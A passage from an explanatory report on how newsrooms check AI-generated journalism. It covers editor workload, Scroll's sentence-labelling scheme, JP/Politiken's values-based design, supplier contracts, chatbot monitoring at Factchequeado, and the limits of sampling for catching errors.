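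- each draft contains eight facts worth checking, and each takes her 33 seconds.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, members of the public took 33 seconds to check a detail against highlighted passages. The other figures are assumptions. Each draft takes about six minutes to check, so she can check about 30 a day.

If the newsroom doubles its output to 60 drafts, she has three minutes for each. After reading a draft, she has 80 seconds left, enough to check two facts. If one of the eight facts is wrong and she picks two at random, she has a one in four chance of finding it. Her manager sees that she has approved twice as many drafts.

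Editors may not even have three hours. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that middle managers were already "super packed" with daily work when she had to ask them to take on AI governance too. An editor that busy can check AI drafts only by taking time from other work, such as her reporters' own stories.

A newsroom can check another 30 drafts by hiring a second editor, but hiring can't keep up with software that adapts text to different readers. In late 2024 the Danish publisher JP/Politiken was working on a tool to make versions of a story for different audiences and channels, according to the Reuters Institute's *These Nordic newsrooms pioneered AI independently of Big Tech*. With five audiences and three channels, one council story would become 15 texts, so an editor who can check 30 texts would cover only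 two stories. Nobody can check a chatbot's answers in advance, because they don't exist until a reader asks a question.

### Scroll puts a limit on reviewing

Sannuta Raghu, who runs AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, told the Reuters Institute that staff go over AI-assisted text with a "fine-tooth comb", even when they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing it. The checking tired them, and Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review.

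People in the experiments on AI errors usually checked too little, while Scroll's staff seem to have worn themselves out by checking a lot. One reviewer could do both on the same day, because a tired editor probably keeps approving drafts at the same speed but stops looking things up.

The Reuters Institute doesn't report how high Scroll's limit is or whether staff now catch more errors. Scroll could find a sensible limit by planting errors in test drafts at different times of day. If reviewers caught eight out of ten errors in their first hour but only five out of ten in their last, the limit would be too high.

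A limit on checking makes the newsroom match its output to what its reviewers can check. This works only if the newsroom holds or drops drafts above the limit. If it publishes them unread, the limit protects only the staff. Scroll's rule is almost the reverse of McClatchy's, which requires a minimum use of its AI tool from some reporters but sets no maximum on checking.

### A label for every sentence

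Raghu has also tried to attach more information to the text itself. In early 2025, her team was working on timelines that software would build from Scroll's 11-year archive, and it needed a way to pull single facts out of old stories without losing their source or context. In *The News Atom*, Raghu (2025) proposes labelling every sentence separately. She compares the labels to the data a digital camera stores with a photograph, such as the time and place.

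One of her examples comes from a Scroll story of 23 May 2025, which reported Donald Trump saying that Apple could face a 25% tariff on iPhones sold in the United States but made elsewhere.

| What the label records | Label for this sentence |
|---|---|
| Kind of information | Observed fact (the alternative is "sensemaking") |
| Role in the story | Action, because this is the main event |
| Source, as the sentence gives it | "President Donald Trump on Friday said" |
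| Direct quotation? | No |
| Names | Donald Trump, Apple, United States, iPhone, each with a number from a public database |
| Event | "2025-05-23 Trump threatens Apple tariff @US" |
| Origin | Scroll.in, "Scroll Staff", date and link |
| Reuse | All rights reserved |

*A simplified selection from the scheme's 15 fields, based on Raghu's examples.*

"Observed fact" here means that Trump made the statement, not that the tariff will come. The scheme gives the same label to a forecast if the sentence attributes it to somebody. The source label therefore matters most. A program that kept "observed fact" but dropped the source would present Trump's threat as a plain fact, which is the attribution drift that Hagar and colleagues found in AI answers.

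The scheme requires the source field only for direct quotations. Software that checked the labels would therefore accept "the councillor said the roof was unsafe" with the source left blank. Requiring the field for every claim and allegation would fix this.

A language model writes the labels first, and a journalist can then correct them. When Raghu tested GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in August 2025, both nearly always labelled speech as a reaction, even when a statement was the story's main event. So she added a rule that the event in the opening sentence counts as the action. When she asked the models to define the terms, Gemini defined "claim" and "allegation" almost identically, although an allegation accuses somebody of wrongdoing and is more likely to bring a lawsuit.

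OpenAI and Google have since released better models, but some of the ambiguity comes from the categories themselves. Raghu herself labels one sentence, about fears that tariffs would cause a trade war, as a consequence in one part of her paper and as an expectation in another. She calls this the most interpretive part of the scheme and wants newsrooms to agree on definitions.

Labels also take time to check. If an editor spends 15 seconds on the labels for each of the 20 sentences in a 400-word story, she adds five minutes to her six-minute check. Most of the benefit has to come from software that uses the labels afterwards.

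For example, when a journalist corrects a sentence, the scheme creates a new record and marks the old one "superseded". If every summary and version kept the identifying numbers of the sentences it came from, the newsroom could find all the texts that repeated the mistake. This would work only inside the newsroom's own systems. Raghu acknowledges that nobody has found a reliable way to keep such information attached once people copy, retype or translate the text.

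The labels can't show whether a sentence is true. A fabricated quotation from a fabricated professor would be labelled with a source, a date and an event like any other. The scheme records who reviewed a sentence and when, but the corrections it lists are to the labels, so an editor could approve them all without checking any facts.

Scroll has begun to use the News Atom. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is working with Raghu to find out whether some version of it could become an industry standard.

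### JP/Politiken starts with the publisher's purpose

JP/Politiken, whose titles include the tabloid Ekstra Bladet and the broadsheet Jyllands-Posten, tries to settle questions of purpose and values before anyone builds a tool. From October 2020 to June 2024, its staff worked with university researchers on AI for news, and they called their method a Values Compass. A publisher first defines its purpose, then connects that purpose to its values, and then uses both to decide what to develop. The values fall into four groups: readers, journalism, business and technology.

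Kasper Lindskow, the company's head of AI, told the Reuters Institute that the work begins with "defining your role in society as a publisher", independently of technology. A local newspaper might decide that its role is to help residents influence the council. Its summary of the swimming-pool story would then have to include the date of the next meeting and how to object. The newspaper could test whether a tool's summaries include these details before buying it. An editor who started from a supplier's demonstration might judge only whether the summaries read well.

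At JP/Politiken, the clearest effects were on the article recommender. The team had built models to predict the emotions an article would arouse, but banned the recommender from using them. It is also barred from suggesting some kinds of article, such as those about violent crime, and can suggest only a limited number on some other topics. These rules apply to every reader's feed, although no editor sees the feeds beforehand. Somebody still has to check that the software correctly identifies stories about violent crime.

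Lindskow managed the project and was the lead author of its report, so he is not a neutral judge of the compass. He also told the Reuters Institute that the values had not led the company to reject any technology outright. Even so, the ban on emotional signals suggests that the compass is not too permissive, since a publisher interested only in clicks would have had good reason to use them.

For articles, the company kept a journalist in the loop. Its writing assistant, Magna, can produce drafts, but Lindskow said the company doesn't intend them to be publishable as they are. Journalists continue working on the drafts and publish them in the usual way. Lindskow considered hallucination a smaller problem than tone and angle if the instructions are strict and the model has to work from supplied material.

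### Faults that appear only across many texts

A wrong angle can be hard to see in a single draft. It is normal for a burglary story to open with the police's account. If an AI tool opens 300 crime stories in a row that way, it has changed the newspaper's coverage, even though an editor could defend each story. Lindskow therefore wants people to examine AI "across the output where you can see patterns", in addition to checking single texts. He expects this to become more necessary as the models improve.

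James Fletcher gave the Reuters Institute the BBC's example of a translation tool's bias toward male pronouns, which is visible across 10,000 texts but not in a single one.

Suppose the tool translates from Finnish, which uses one word for "he" and "she", and that a fair tool would choose "he" half the time when the text gives no clue. An editor who finds "he" in six of ten such translations learns very little, because a fair tool would produce six or more 38% of the time. Finding "he" in 6,000 of 10,000 would rule out chance, since a fair tool would almost always produce between 4,800 and 5,200.

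She would also have to count the pronouns for each occupation separately. CNTI warns that translation tools may assume that doctors are men and nurses are women, and in a total count these two errors could cancel out and make the tool look fair. She would need something to compare the counts with, such as human translations of the same texts, because a high count of "he" is correct if most of the stories are about men's football.

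A person who looks for patterns therefore has to suspect something first. JP/Politiken had hoped readers would help, so it told them whenever an algorithm had affected what they saw and invited comments. Lindskow said they didn't send any. He added that readers say they care about algorithms when asked, but their behaviour doesn't show it.

### When the tool belongs to a supplier

Lindskow prefers to build important tools in-house, partly because a supplier may have designed its product to maximise revenue, and partly because publishers have already become too dependent on large technology companies. But he accepts that some generative models need more resources than a publisher has. Van Drunen, in *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies*, points out that media organisations also depend on outside companies for the infrastructure to develop and run AI tools,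 so a newspaper that designs its own summariser may still rely on another company's model.

The contract may offer little protection. *A nightmare to control* (Piasecki and Helberger, 2025), which CNTI cites, examined 16 sets of terms and found that most let the supplier change them without notice. The study, which also draws on interviews with 12 lawyers, technologists and managers at media organisations, identifies suppliers' greater bargaining power as a barrier to reducing risk by contract.

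A change in the terms doesn't necessarily mean the model has changed. But the terms may be the only place where the supplier promises, for example, not to reuse a newsroom's documents, and that promise gives little protection if the supplier can withdraw it without notice.

Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated better terms with its supplier, Botalite. In March 2025 it launched ChatMigrante, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers questions about immigration, such as what rights people have if the authorities detain them. Botalite agreed to test the chatbot automatically at regular intervals, and Factchequeado runs its own evaluation every two weeks. Factchequeado's evaluations are especially useful because they can reveal changes that Botalite hasn't announced.

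Most newsrooms would struggle to get the same agreement. Botalite is the technology arm of Maldita, the Spanish fact-checker that helped set up Factchequeado, so the two had reasons to cooperate. A regional newspaper with a standard subscription to a large company's chatbot has no such connection, but it can still ask the tool the same 50 questions every two weeks and compare the answers.

Editors at Factchequeado can't read ChatMigrante's answers before users do, so they control its sources. They choose the official documents and articles it draws on and update them weekly, according to Factchequeado (2025). The Online News Association's *ChatMigrante* also describes a dashboard for constant monitoring. However, immigration rules can change overnight, and a weekly update may leave the chatbot up to seven days behind. If a fault appeared just after a fortnightly evaluation and affected a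 question that 20 people asked each day, 280 people could get a wrong answer before the next evaluation, unless the supplier's tests or the dashboard revealed the fault sooner.

A more general chatbot from the same organisation passes a question to the editorial team when it can't find an answer, according to Factchequeado (2026). This helps with gaps in the material and shows the editors what people want to know. It doesn't help when the chatbot finds a wrong answer and presents it as correct, because the question then doesn't reach the editors.

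Checking a batch of answers at least gives a newsroom an error rate. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, analysed answers from the first weeks of its own chatbot and judged 94% adequate and 6% insufficient, Nieman Lab reported. Those figures come from an early test of an older model and do not measure ChatMigrante's performance. But a newsroom that repeated the check every month would notice if the share of insufficient answers rose from 6% to 12%.

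### Blame without control, and two ways to cover company earnings

Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who founded a research lab at Schibsted, thinks newsrooms are wrong to treat responsible AI as a synonym for human oversight. In *Are human journalists truly irreplaceable?*, she argues that oversight doesn't scale as systems grow more complex and can't cover content that changes for each reader. Beyond some point, she writes, the human in the loop has no meaningful influence and becomes a moral crumple zone. The editor with 60 drafts and three hours is close to that point, though a manager could have given her 30 drafts instead.

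Stenbom Swedling's other objection would hold even if reviewers had enough time. She argues that newsrooms waste most of what people can do if journalists' main job is to approve what machines produce. She illustrates this with two ways of covering companies' earnings.

In one newsroom, AI agents collect the companies' filings, write the articles and distribute them immediately. The journalists are there mainly to be liable if something goes wrong. In the other, agents still write basic reports, but they also flag unusual patterns, suggest connections to wider economic or political events and prepare summaries for reporters, who decide what matters, where to investigate further and whom to interview.

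The second newsroom is clearly a better place to be a journalist, and its readers would learn things that no filing contains. But her example leaves open who checks the basic reports. If the newsroom publishes them, it has as many unread texts as the first newsroom. If they go only to the reporters, an error can still reach readers through a reporter who trusts the summary. The reporters also depend on what the agents flag. A company that hides bad news in an ordinary-looking filing might go unnoticed, so someone should occasionally read some of the filings the agents did not flag.

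Her essay is an argument about how to organise work and includes no measurements of either arrangement. It is still a useful corrective for newsrooms that promise a human in the loop without considering what else that person might be doing.

### Can sampling answer for a story?

Someone still has to answer for each story, however a newsroom divides the work. A councillor misquoted in an AI report has the same complaint whether the newspaper published ten articles that day or a thousand. Stenbom Swedling doesn't deny this, but she objects to making that responsibility the journalist's main job.

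Sorrentino and colleagues give a fuller account of such responsibility, which includes being able to trace how a decision was made and giving the people it affects a way to contest it. An editor can do both for a story she never read, as long as the newsroom has kept the sources, the instructions and the published text. But she also needs to have taken reasonable care beforehand, and sampling has a serious weakness in this respect.

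Suppose a newsroom publishes 1,000 short AI texts a day and editors check a random 50, recognising every fault they see. At six minutes per text, the check takes five hours. If the tool starts omitting speakers' names from 5% of its texts, the editors have a better than 90% chance of finding an example on the first day. They have only a 5% chance of finding an invented quotation that appears in a single text. Editors can therefore use sampling to detect common faults, but they are unlikely to catch an isolated misquotation this way.

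The newsroom could do better by choosing which texts get a full check. Simple software could pick out every text with quotation marks or an accusation against a named person, and hold it until an editor had compared it with the source. If 30 of the 1,000 texts qualified, one editor could check them in her three hours. Labels like Scroll's would make the selection easier, and an automated checker like VG's could scan all 1,000 and add any suspicious ones to the editor's list.

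Some dangerous texts would still get through. For example, the sentence "The roof was unsafe" has no quotation marks and names nobody, but it may be a councillor's opinion with the attribution missing. The editors would need to keep sampling the texts the software let through. In the European Union, any of these texts they didn't read would also need an AI label if it concerned a matter of public interest.

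The person responsible for such a system needs the power to stop it. If the sample shows that the tool has dropped speakers' names from 5% of texts, she must be able to switch it off the same day, without waiting for a product team to agree. Otherwise she is in the same position as the overloaded editor but takes the blame for 1,000 texts instead of 60.

Errors in a chatbot's answers, like errors in The Washington Post's personal podcasts, are hard to correct because the newsroom has to find out who received them. ChatMigrante doesn't store personal data, which is an important protection for people who fear deportation. But this means that if Factchequeado discovers a wrong answer about a visa deadline, it can correct the database and publish a warning but probably can't contact the person who relied on the answer.
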